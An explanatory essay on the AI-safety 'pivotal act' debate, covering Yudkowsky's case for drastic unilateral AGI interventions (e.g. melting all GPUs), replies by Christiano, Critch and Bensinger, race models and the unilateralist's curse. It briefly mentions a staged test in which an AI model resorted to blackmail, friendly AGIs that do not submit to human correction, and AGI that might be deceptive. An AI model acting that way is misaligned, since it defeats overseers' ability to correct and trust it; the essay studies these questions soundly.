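# The pivotal act debate: should AI safety strategy plan drastic unilateral interventions?

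## What is a pivotal act, and why did MIRI think one was needed?

In discussions of the risks of advanced AI, a pivotal act is a single large action that would decisively improve humanity's chance of survival. People who use the term usually picture a small group using a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.

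Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. An aligned AI reliably does what its developers intend and does not turn against people. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody is on course to align an AGI, and that an unaligned one would kill everybody. The most famous example of a pivotal act is to burn all graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run large AI models.

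Some critics deny that the world needs such an act. Others, including Andrew Critch in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), argue that planning one is itself dangerous because it frightens rival developers. MIRI now favours an international halt to AGI development. The argument that the world needs a pivotal act came before these disputes, which are hard to understand without it.

### The definition and its guard

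Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (Raemon, 2022) quotes his definition as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year horizon excludes most good deeds, whose effects fade by then, and leaves those that affect whether humanity survives the arrival of superhuman AI.

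Yudkowsky calls this a guarded definition, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and a researcher wants to write about self-driving trucks and unemployment, a paper they know how to finish. Unemployment could slow the economy, a slow economy could make countries more hostile to each other, and hostility could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Any of those links might hold, but the paper would still be one small influence among many and would hardly change the chance of human survival.

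Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion about an AI sealed up so tightly that it can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It would advance mathematics, which may help alignment research, but everyone else would go on building AI as before. He adds that if somebody thought of a pivotal use for the theorem prover, MIRI would make it a research priority.

A deck of cards illustrates the threshold. It holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards. The dealer deals until a black ace (ruin) or a red ace (a good future) turns up, or until some other card stops the deal. Adding or removing ordinary cards makes no important difference, nor does dealing one per cent faster or slower. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal, whereas one that changes the aces from 10 per cent red to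 90 per cent red is pivotal even though it doesn't end the game.

In the main worked example, developers have an AI that can build molecular machinery but isn't allowed to model human minds in any detail. They use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher about 27 years to work for every day that passes outside. The researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail, so this doesn't save the world by itself, but the outcome no longer depends on a race with everyone else at equal speed.

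A pivotal act is anything that drastically raises the odds of a good outcome. Uploading researchers would qualify, even though it doesn't stop anyone else from building AI. Many writers use the term more narrowly to mean shutting down every rival AI project, and Yudkowsky's own later wording leans toward that meaning.

"Pivotal" originally applied to disasters as well, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This made it hard to say, for example, how difficult pivotal acts tend to be, since destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. In November 2021 MIRI changed the Arbital entry to match how people by then used the term in conversation. "Pivotal act" now covers only good events, "existential catastrophe" covers the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

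The change came just as the term was spreading. Raemon first heard people discuss it in 2020 and noticed it becoming popular when MIRI published a series of conversations in late 2021. LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, has an index of posts called *Pivotal Acts*, which lists nothing older than the first of those conversations.

### Reasoning backwards from a good future

By then MIRI had already published the strategic picture that the concept fits into, in a fundraising post (MIRI 2017). It worked backwards from a desired outcome, asking how that outcome would most likely come about and repeating the question for each answer until it reached something people could do at the time.

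The goal is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. Nobody can say with much confidence what that would look like, and rushing to lock in one conception of it would probably be a catastrophic mistake. So humanity first needs a stable period to gain knowledge and judgment, and to fully solve alignment. That period cannot begin until the end of what MIRI calls the acute risk period, the time during which some group could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI.

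MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require a new technology, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an early AGI carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. This would take what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI, an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end that period. Each additional capability would also have to be aligned and would give the system another way to fail.

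According to MIRI, the developers of such a system would need strong security, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a large enough lead over competitors to spend substantial time on safety. They would also need to understand what each part of their system was doing, which would require steering research early towards designs that make this possible. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions. Its own work addressed the last one, through the search for designs that are easier to align.

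MIRI corrected two misreadings of this. Some readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", as though developers should do the least safety work they could get away with. MIRI meant that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities to the minimum. Others took the chain for MIRI's own organisational plan. MIRI was describing what would probably have happened if things turned out well, not proposing to build an AGI and end the acute risk period itself.

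The conditional form also limits how much the chain of reasoning can prove. The most likely path to a good outcome may still be unlikely, and there may be other paths. In a 2017 footnote, MIRI acknowledged that other paths were less probable but still deserved some of the world's resources. Yudkowsky took a considerably stronger position five years later.

### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Points 4 to 7 of the list contain the case for a pivotal act. As a chain of premises it goes roughly like this:

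1. Once one group can destroy the world with AGI, others soon can. Yudkowsky's figure is five more groups within two years, with weaker and weaker groups to follow as chips and algorithms improve.
2. If the powerful groups all hold back, they only postpone the danger. To remove it, progress in both hardware and software would have to stop completely, across the whole Earth.
3. A group that builds a weak and therefore harmless AI does not stop the others. A sponge is harmless too, and owning one does not prevent a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
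4. So, while only one or a few groups have AGI, somebody must use it for a task large enough to prevent the rest from building an unaligned one. This is the pivotal act.
5. No AI that is safe merely because it is weak can perform such a task.

It follows that somebody must align an AGI that is already able to kill everyone, and must do so before the careless groups catch up. Yudkowsky discussed an earlier version of this argument in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more hopeful about alignment. Yudkowsky suggested that, at best, there would be a window of three months to two years in which very few groups had AGI.

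These points come near the top of a list that is mostly about how hard alignment is, and they are meant to rule out the hope that developers could simply stick to weak systems they know how to control. That plan would require what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act", one that prevents others from creating dangerous AI but requires only an AI too weak to be dangerous itself. He says flatly that there are none. If people could do such a thing unaided, he argues, they could do it now without waiting for AI. If they cannot, because their opponents are about as capable as they are, they must rely on an AI that can work out what they could not, and that AI would no longer be weak enough to be safe. He adds that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and found nothing.

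The dilemma may be too simple. It omits the case in which an AI does work that people fully understand, but much faster and in much greater quantity. Such work might be out of reach today because there are too few people to do it. It is an open question whether enough of it could make the world safe without any one system becoming dangerous, and failing to find one weak act that would be enough by itself does not settle that question.

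### What "burn all GPUs" is for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all the GPUs in the world, though he adds that he does not advocate it. In the more detailed version from the 2021 conversation, the developers build self-replicating, molecular-scale machines and release them into the open air to melt every GPU and do nothing else.

Yudkowsky considers burning GPUs a poor choice of act because the machines would have to find their targets in the full complexity of the real world, and the developers would have to get an enormous number of details right. He has in mind a different act that would be easier to align, but he doesn't name it because it is also outside the Overton window (the range of policies that the public and officials will discuss as acceptable). He uses burning GPUs as a stand-in and describes it as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would require.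 This lets him discuss the power and political shock involved while still telling anyone who is outraged that he does not plan to do it. He could not say that if burning GPUs took exactly the least power that would suffice, because it would then be the right thing to do.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposed alignment methods, asking how each would align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many fail, either because the resulting system would be too weak to do this or because a system powerful enough would no longer be easy to align. Developers also could not learn by trial and error, because people would notice the first failed attempt.

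This seems a fair test of alignment methods, provided that it sets the required level of power correctly, which is harder to establish. An overestimate gives only an upper bound on the power required, but the claim that no weak system would be enough needs a lower bound. Yudkowsky has not disclosed the act he prefers, so readers have to trust him that it needs an AGI nearly as powerful as the overestimate implies.

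### Must it be a single act?

The best-known reply comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that the takeover could be abrupt, and that "don't build powerful AI" is a very difficult policy to carry out. But he thinks the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act is misguided.

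He argues that aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. In his view, "no particular act needs to be pivotal", and looking for one leads to unrealistic pictures of what AI laboratories should do.

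Christiano also objects on political grounds. Many of Yudkowsky's examples give one laboratory overwhelming power, which it uses only for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano says that preferring this route to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence about how governments behave. A successful policy of restriction would be historically unusual, but he considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky considers humanity's survival, which weakens Yudkowsky's case for dismissing policy as a long shot.

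*AGI Ruin*, written before Christiano's reply, answers part of this. Yudkowsky imagines releasing a language model on social media to give everyone scientifically literate arguments. He thinks this would be good, but that some laboratory or open-source group would still destroy the world within a year, because persuasion and research don't stop a group that ignores them.

In 2021, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act could be making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do this would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that both are more dangerous than engineering molecular machines. He thought anyone who could safely run such an AI should use it for some other pivotal act first.

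Ngo called this a crux, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about it too. Christiano expects AI to get better at research gradually. He expects weaker systems to be proposing ideas, finding flaws in them and suggesting fixes long before any system can build the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's stories. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he thinks, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also thinks people can check this work, since in almost every field verifying a result is much easier than producing it. The many-contributions view looks sound if AI becomes useful for alignment well before it becomes lethally powerful, but if both happen together, Yudkowsky is right that the help comes too late to be safe. Christiano says he states his disagreements mostly without argument, so his list is better evidence of where he and Yudkowsky disagree than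 of who is right.

Only the "free energy" point deals directly with a group that will not listen. The hope is that by the time a careless developer switches on a dangerous AGI, aligned systems will already control the resources it would need. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that they could keep control of them. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or social resilience to be enough. He thinks the remaining options may be extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not submit to human correction, or building a massive defence system.

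A massive defence system is not obviously an act, though. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. This term leaves the form of the defence open but keeps Yudkowsky's requirement that somebody align an AI capable enough to serve in it. His premises seem to support no more than this. If dangerous AGI spreads from group to group, and neither restraint nor weak systems stop it, then something must prevent or withstand each later attempt for as long as the danger lasts. But the premises don't require one group to do this, or to do it in a single action.

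### Rebuilt chips and borrowed time

The phrase "for as long as the danger lasts" is a particular problem for the GPU example. Destroying the chips would leave the engineers, the designs and the demand for computing intact, so production would start again unless the group responsible also stopped the factories. People who did not know why their hardware had melted, or did not accept the reason, would want to replace it. The group would have to keep melting each new batch, and perhaps put down the resistance that this provoked.

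In the discussion under Raemon's post, one defender of the concept answers that the pivotal acts he has seen from Yudkowsky all allow as long a delay as necessary. Self-replicating machines could presumably stay in the air and melt new chips as they appeared. That meets the engineering objection but concedes the political one, because destroying chips indefinitely amounts to permanent control over what everyone else may build. Some defenders prefer a milder variant of the upload example, in which thousands of fast-running copies of the best thinkers monitor AGI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happens. This variant spares property but still requires somebody to keep watch indefinitely, with the power to intervene.

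Raemon complains that people apply the term to anything that postpones AGI by a few years or decades, which the definition does not allow. The same defender replies that a short delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan that needs only that much time. For example, six years is enough if humanity has a plan that will succeed provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Another commenter's default version is to hold AGI back for ten years and spend them on alignment, which he thinks will be a lot easier once people know what AGI looks like. He does not expect it to be easy enough to solve in six months, the lead he thought OpenAI had at the time.

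The defender is wary of plans that depend on achieving something new within a fixed number of years, and prefers an open-ended delay. But even with an open-ended delay and no rivals left, the people in charge could face pressure from within their own group or from the public to settle the long-run future quickly, which is the mistake MIRI's stable period is meant to prevent. By definition, an act that gains too little time isn't pivotal, so nobody can know beforehand whether a proposed act is pivotal. A group deciding whether to go ahead would need to know that.

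### A false break?

One commenter on Raemon's post would drop the concept of a pivotal act. He argues that it draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and pushes people to think up heroic deeds, which are mostly not how complex systems become safe. His example is a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by adding layers of defence and intervening at many points, so that a failure in one place does not spread. He grants that an armed team that burst into the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down would have prevented the disaster, but argues that most of the safety in nuclear power does not come from acts like that. He also challenges readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

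Rob Bensinger of MIRI replies that the objection is too general to be useful. One event may seldom decide a complex situation, he says, but that rule of thumb doesn't help anyone recognize an exception, and people who rely on it in an exceptional case die. He argues that AGI is new in history and has its own causes and effects, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence about it. In his view, AGI destroys the world by default, and he sees no smooth process that would take humanity from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate action.

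The critic thinks such smooth paths exist. Developers may find that aligned systems perform and sell better. Commercial incentives would then favor safety, and they could grow strong without any event that seemed important at the time. He does not claim that these incentives are enough by themselves. Bensinger gives no argument that they must be too weak, beyond his general view of where AGI leads.

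Raemon ends up somewhere between them. He admits to being confused about pivotal acts and thinks it plausible that a plan need not be all-or-nothing. But he worries that many plans sound helpful and yet, even combined, would not end the acute risk period. The critic accepts that it is worth asking what safe end any plan implies, but he does not accept that many small changes generally fail to add up to one.

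## Does planning a pivotal act make the world more dangerous?

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that planning a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous. The post appeared on 19 April 2022, about two months before *AGI Ruin*. Critch was responding to an argument he had already heard from dozens of people in and around the effective altruism and rationalist communities. At least a dozen of them were serious. Others said that some lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but backed off when he pressed them. Critch wanted less of this joking too, because it could frighten people who didn't realise the speaker was exaggerating.

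Critch objects to a narrower set of acts than Yudkowsky's definition covers. He is criticizing plans for a lab to use AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project, where "forcibly" covers any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The lab might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to wreck hardware, flood the media with generated campaigns to get its rivals shut down by law, or threaten them. Yudkowsky also counts uploading fifty researchers as a pivotal act, but Critch doesn't list it, and most of his objections don't apply to it.

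### The missing step

The argument Critch attacks has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

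Critch accepts the first step, and he accepts the second after changing "the group allows" to "the world allows". Most of his case depends on that change. If the world lets careless projects continue, then anyone with the power to stop them could do so, and the conclusion no longer follows. A lab will probably develop surprising capabilities well before it has AGI. It can show these to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and the outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch still wants technology companies to advise on the rules and help carry them out, but he objects to one company doing all the work and making all the judgment calls.

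This seems logically right, because the conclusion needs a further premise, that nobody except the lab will act in time. But several commenters replied that supporters of pivotal acts hold that premise, so they are pessimists about institutions and have committed no fallacy. One remarked that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Someone who believes the job belongs to the United Nations still needs a way to make it care.

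A regulator with legal powers doesn't need to persuade a lab, so Yudkowsky's point that persuasion cannot stop a lab that ignores it doesn't settle the matter. Somebody still has to persuade the regulator soon enough, which labs have since tried to do. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the company's blackmail exercise, a staged test in which an AI model resorted to blackmail, was meant to provide something visceral to describe to policymakers who had never thought about misalignment. Yildirim (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on safety in September 2026, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. The companies' talk of antitrust law also made many people suspect ulterior motives.

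So labs do take evidence to outsiders, roughly as Critch hoped. It is much less clear whether the outsiders can act fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one usable line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. A commenter on Critch's post had suggested shortening the delay by preparing for a shock such as COVID-19, which can change officials' priorities even though it doesn't make them any smarter. People who already know the officials and have designs ready can then get approval much faster.

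Another commenter questioned the second step, which Critch had conceded. The commenter suggested that a safe AGI might protect people while rival projects continued, by deploying vaccines, deterring attacks and helping groups reach agreements. But the commenter saw a major limitation in that safety takes time, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one.

### Harms that come before the act

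Critch also argues that intending to carry out a pivotal act does damage even if the lab never gets the chance to do it. The damage begins with hiring, because the lab needs people who will take, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to collaborate in good faith with other institutions, which then stop wanting to work with them.

Distrust also spreads inside the lab. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, and a new recruit who voices an opinion common outside the lab may look like someone who could defect from the plan. If the lab eventually gets a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can defend themselves or shut the lab down. Critch expects this to make rash decisions hard to stop.

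Rival companies react too, once staff who change jobs bring them news of the plan. They learn that the lab is willing to invade their property, and their employees may fear for their own safety, since an operation against hardware could go wrong and hurt people. The companies also see a contest whose winner will control the future and apply its own pet theory of alignment. Critch predicts that the fear and the contest will make everyone more desperate and less careful.

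These are predictions, and he cites no lab that adopted such a plan and suffered for it. By his own account, the successful labs provided no such case, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy. Later work gives the mechanism some support. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer races because it believes its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own, and reports that prominent AI figures have justified their part in the race this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that worry about a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners and lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that well-armed governments would be highly motivated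 to seize or destroy an AI capable of disempowering them.

All of this concerns the fear that one lab will gain a decisive advantage, which a lab close to AGI would cause whatever its intentions. A known plan to shut down everyone else would presumably increase that fear, but nobody has measured by how much. If the leading labs raced without such plans, some of the harm that Critch attributes to the intention to carry out a pivotal act would have happened anyway.

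A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum built a small model to isolate the effect of the plan. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate. Accelerating carries a probability p of catastrophe. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both developers, and the status quo is worth 0. A developer gets u if it builds the first friendly AI and v if its rival does, where u is at least slightly larger than v.

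If the first friendly AI takes control of all other AI development, as in a pivotal act, the world runs the risk p only once, however many developers race. A developer whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining, and it gains an even chance of winning. Joining is therefore always the better choice for that developer, however small the difference between u and v.

If the winner cannot stop the loser, two racers create two separate chances of catastrophe. A developer then gains by joining only when (1 − p)(u + v)/2 − p is greater than v. With p = 0.1 and v = 1, it would have to value its own success about 44 per cent more than its rival's. So in this model, the prospect of a pivotal act does drive the race. But the model has only two developers, and both are safe if they both stop. Yudkowsky assumes that weaker groups keep arriving, in which case stopping would not keep the two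 developers safe.

### Who should be able to switch the hardware off?

Critch does not object to destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. His "Idea A" is that humanity should develop the means to do it, for example non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics and can be deployed quickly and widely. He says a weapon that affects only hardware is much better than explosives or brainwashing campaigns.

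Idea B is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these devices. Critch thinks well-intentioned people arrive at A and slide into B. He rejects B partly because of the distrust, racing and fear already described. He also objects that invading other people's property is threatening even when humans do it, and that an AGI that carries out the invasion, or even recommends it, might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its developers don't understand.

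Idea A doesn't specify who acts for humanity. The irresponsible nation in Critch's example would have good reason to fear whoever held the devices. When Critch returned to pulse emitters in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked who would run them, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Still, the separation helps because it keeps the weapon away from a company that is competing with its targets, and because pulse emitters don't require anyone to trust an untested AGI.

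### Does the taboo have costs of its own?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomes Critch's interest in routes that involve many institutions, but objects to treating pivotal acts as villainous and shunning people who speak in favour of them. He argues that someone who thinks humanity will probably manage without a pivotal act, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it will need one, should both promote the alternatives and reduce the stigma. Otherwise, he says, humanity gives up in advance on the cases where an act is necessary. He places most of his own hope in somebody carrying out a pivotal act.

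Bensinger also thinks disaster is more likely if a lab with no plan improvises rashly at the last minute than if people have spent years discussing what to do. Critch instead expects rashness from a lab that has a plan, and neither can point to an example of what he predicts.

Bensinger says "safer" can mean that an actor is less likely to cause harm or that the world is less likely to suffer it. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk that a test would do harm, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. Similarly, a lab that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but the world may be no less likely to suffer one. Most of the harms Critch lists concern the first meaning. Only the racing and the fear, which change how other labs behave, concern the second.

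One of Bensinger's opponents gives an act planned as a pivotal act a 2 to 5 per cent chance of turning out to be the solution, and says the stigma on LessWrong is against people who propose to steer more gently, rather than people who propose pivotal acts. Bensinger offered to publicly encourage people to take the gentler proposals seriously, while giving them a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution, if Critch and others did the same for pivotal acts.

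The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Critch asks AGI developers not to intend to carry out a pivotal act, and asks everybody to stop joking about it. Outsiders can still analyze pivotal acts seriously without going against either request, and Idea A would need a lot of that analysis.

One commenter argues instead that the lab's attitude hardly matters, because by the time the lab can act it will have an AGI to consult. If the AGI is aligned and acts on its own judgment, it will choose a unilateral act only when that is best. If it is more like an obedient tool, the lab will ask it what to do, and it will talk the lab out of a bad plan or into a good one. Rivals can foresee this, so the commenter doesn't expect the lab's stated intentions to affect the race.

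That would require rivals to believe, years ahead, that the lab will succeed at alignment, that it will seek its AGI's advice and follow it, and that "best" will mean best for them too. An AGI that reliably does what its developers intend may only give the developers better ways to get what they want. And if the lab has wrongly concluded that its AGI is aligned, the AGI's advice can't be trusted.

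The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a middle position. He agrees that founding a company to commit a pivotal act is not necessarily a good idea, but suggests that if good people happen to have an AI able to destroy all competing projects, perhaps they should use it. Their position would be evidence that AI was advancing very fast, that other groups were probably close behind, and that existing regulation had been too weak to stop them. Alexander doubts that such a norm would speed up the race, because bad people can seize power regardless of the norm, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to build such an AI first.

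The last claim is doubtful. Developers who trusted each other that much would have little reason to race now, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A lab that starts preparing to act on the norm also turns it into an intention. Bensinger, who expects the first AGIs to be powerful enough for a pivotal act, wants labs to start preparing early and to make this scenario more central to their planning, which brings back most of what Critch fears.

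### An illustration with numbers

Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides part. The figures here are invented. Let d be the risk of catastrophe if the lab makes no plan, and q the chance that a lab with a plan gets to carry it out. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if it does, and r the extra risk, from racing and fear, if it never gets the chance. With the plan, the total risk is qa + (1 − q)(d + r). This is lower than d only if

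q(d − a) > (1 − q)r.

The left side is how much the plan reduces expected risk through the cases in which the lab acts, and the right side is how much it adds through the cases in which the lab doesn't. Suppose q = 0.1, d = 0.9 and a = 0.5. The plan then helps only if r is below about 0.044. A rise in risk of about 4.4 percentage points in the many cases where the lab never acts would cancel the benefit of cutting the risk from 0.9 to 0.5 in the few cases where it does. If d is 0.2 and a is still 0.5, the act is more dangerous than doing nothing, and the plan never helps.

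The objection about racing loses its force when d is very high, because risk cannot exceed 1. When d is 0.95, racing can add at most 0.05, which is the break-even point for these values of q and a. Anyone who puts d above 0.95 should favour the plan even if it made catastrophe certain whenever the lab failed to act. This may be why Critch considers the harms he describes so serious, while people at MIRI consider them minor.

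Alexander's point means that the d on the left should be the risk in cases where a lab is able to act, which could be well above the average. Somebody who puts the overall risk at 0.2 might put it at 0.8 in such a case. With a = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the plan would then help if r stayed below about 0.033. Optimists can therefore consistently support his norm, provided it causes less racing than an openly declared plan.

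The value of a is no easier to estimate. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves gradually, the first AGI won't be able to build machines that melt GPUs. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking, then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. This attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war. The people in charge might also become too afraid to act, which would lower q.

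### Dice, keys and fifty per cent

Bensinger's opponent concludes from this kind of calculation that people who are nearly sure of doom may favour acts that make the outcome more variable, since they have little to lose. The opponent expects people who are only somewhat more hopeful to be much less keen, especially when the plans are vague about what could go wrong.

Bensinger accepts the general point but thinks it misdescribes pivotal acts. He compares a pivotal act to a very specific key for a very specific lock, whereas the gambler comparison describes someone who wants to re-roll the dice. He thinks good outcomes require many particular things to go right, and the dispute is over whether some pivotal act is among them. In terms of the example, he is claiming that a well-chosen act has a low a, and that without one d stays high. If a were 0.1 instead of 0.5, with d at 0.9, the plan could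 tolerate an r of nearly 0.09. That is a real difference, but the lab still has to judge whether it has chosen the right act before trying it, and the plan makes racing worse even if the lab never gets to attempt the act.

Before the list in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that performed a pivotal engineering task with a "less than fifty percent" chance of killing more than a billion people. He is explaining how little he means by "alignment". He counts the problem as solved if anyone survives, and doesn't require proof of safety or an AI that shares every human value. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting from certain death to anything less, and that developers who managed this could probably bring the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort.

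The figure is therefore a threshold for success. Yudkowsky is not forecasting a 50 per cent risk or recommending that developers stop work when they reach it. But he says he would accept that figure, and by his own argument the developers face a deadline. If their rivals were months away and the extra effort had to wait, his remark implies that they should go ahead.

If Yudkowsky's estimate of the alternative is right, the gamble is hard to fault. If nearly all of the world's eight billion people will otherwise die, a gamble with at most an even chance of killing them all at least halves the expected deaths. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent expects 1.6 billion deaths without the gamble. Taking it could lower that figure to about half a billion or raise it to as many as four billion, depending on how far above a billion the death toll might go. Yudkowsky doesn't say what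 such a person should accept, or why people who reject his estimate should bear a risk that only his estimate justifies. A lab that acted alone would make this decision for everyone using its own estimate of the risk of extinction without the gamble. If that estimate was too high, the lab could take a gamble that increased the expected deaths.

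## Does the unilateralist's curse count against acting alone?

Several labs might estimate, in good faith, how the world would fare without a pivotal act, and they would get different answers. The lab that acts will be the one whose answer most favours acting, and this selection is a statistical reason to distrust that answer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

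One of their examples is the rabbit in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have imported some. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought in a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. They multiplied, destroyed large areas of farmland and became Australia's most hated pest. Everyone else's restraint could not prevent this once one person thought importing rabbits was a good idea.

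Austin also wanted something to hunt, but the curse arises even when everyone involved cares only about the common good.

### The model

Suppose each of N agents can undertake an initiative without the others' consent. The initiative's true value to the world is V, and each agent wants to go ahead only if V is positive. Nobody knows V, but each agent estimates it as V plus a random error d, which is independent of the others' errors. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x.

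If V is negative, nobody should act. An agent correctly holds back when V + d is at most zero, which means that d is at most −V. The chance of this is F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N agents hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. So the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Now let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that somebody acts is then as follows, for a harmful initiative (V = −1) and for one twice as harmful (V = −2):

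| Agents | V = −1 | V = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

The group leans towards acting even though no individual agent does, because the highest estimate decides whether the group acts, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item. The average estimate would be a much better guide, and it would improve as the group grew.

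The opposite mistake is rare. If V is +1, the chance that five agents all wrongly hold back is about one in 10,000.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to counter the curse. Under this principle, in a unilateralist situation, where any member of a group can act regardless of the rest, someone acting for the common good should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias toward action. They describe three ways to do this.

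If the agents pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, they may come to agree. But this takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

An agent who can't consult anyone can discount its own estimate by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else thought it a bad idea, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. Careful bidders at auctions do the same when they bid less than they think the item is worth. Suppose that V comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the errors are as before. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1.

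Raising the threshold makes harmful actions less likely, but it also makes agents more likely to miss good ones. When V is −1, the chance that at least one of four agents acts falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent if they use a threshold of 1 instead of trusting their own estimates. When V is +1, the same threshold leaves a 6 per cent chance that none of them acts, which would happen very rarely if they trusted their own estimates.

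Under the last method, agents keep their own opinions but let the group decide, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work, because tall people are no more likely than short ones to overestimate V. But everyone would then depend on the tallest person's judgment, and nobody would accept the rule. Bostrom and colleagues prefer rules such as obeying existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or, when the agents can't hold a vote, imagining how it would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

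### When one refusal is enough

The same reasoning works in reverse when a good initiative needs everyone's agreement, because the more people who must agree, the more likely it is that one will refuse. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so Baldr remained there. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may come from an honest misjudgment of what is good for the world.

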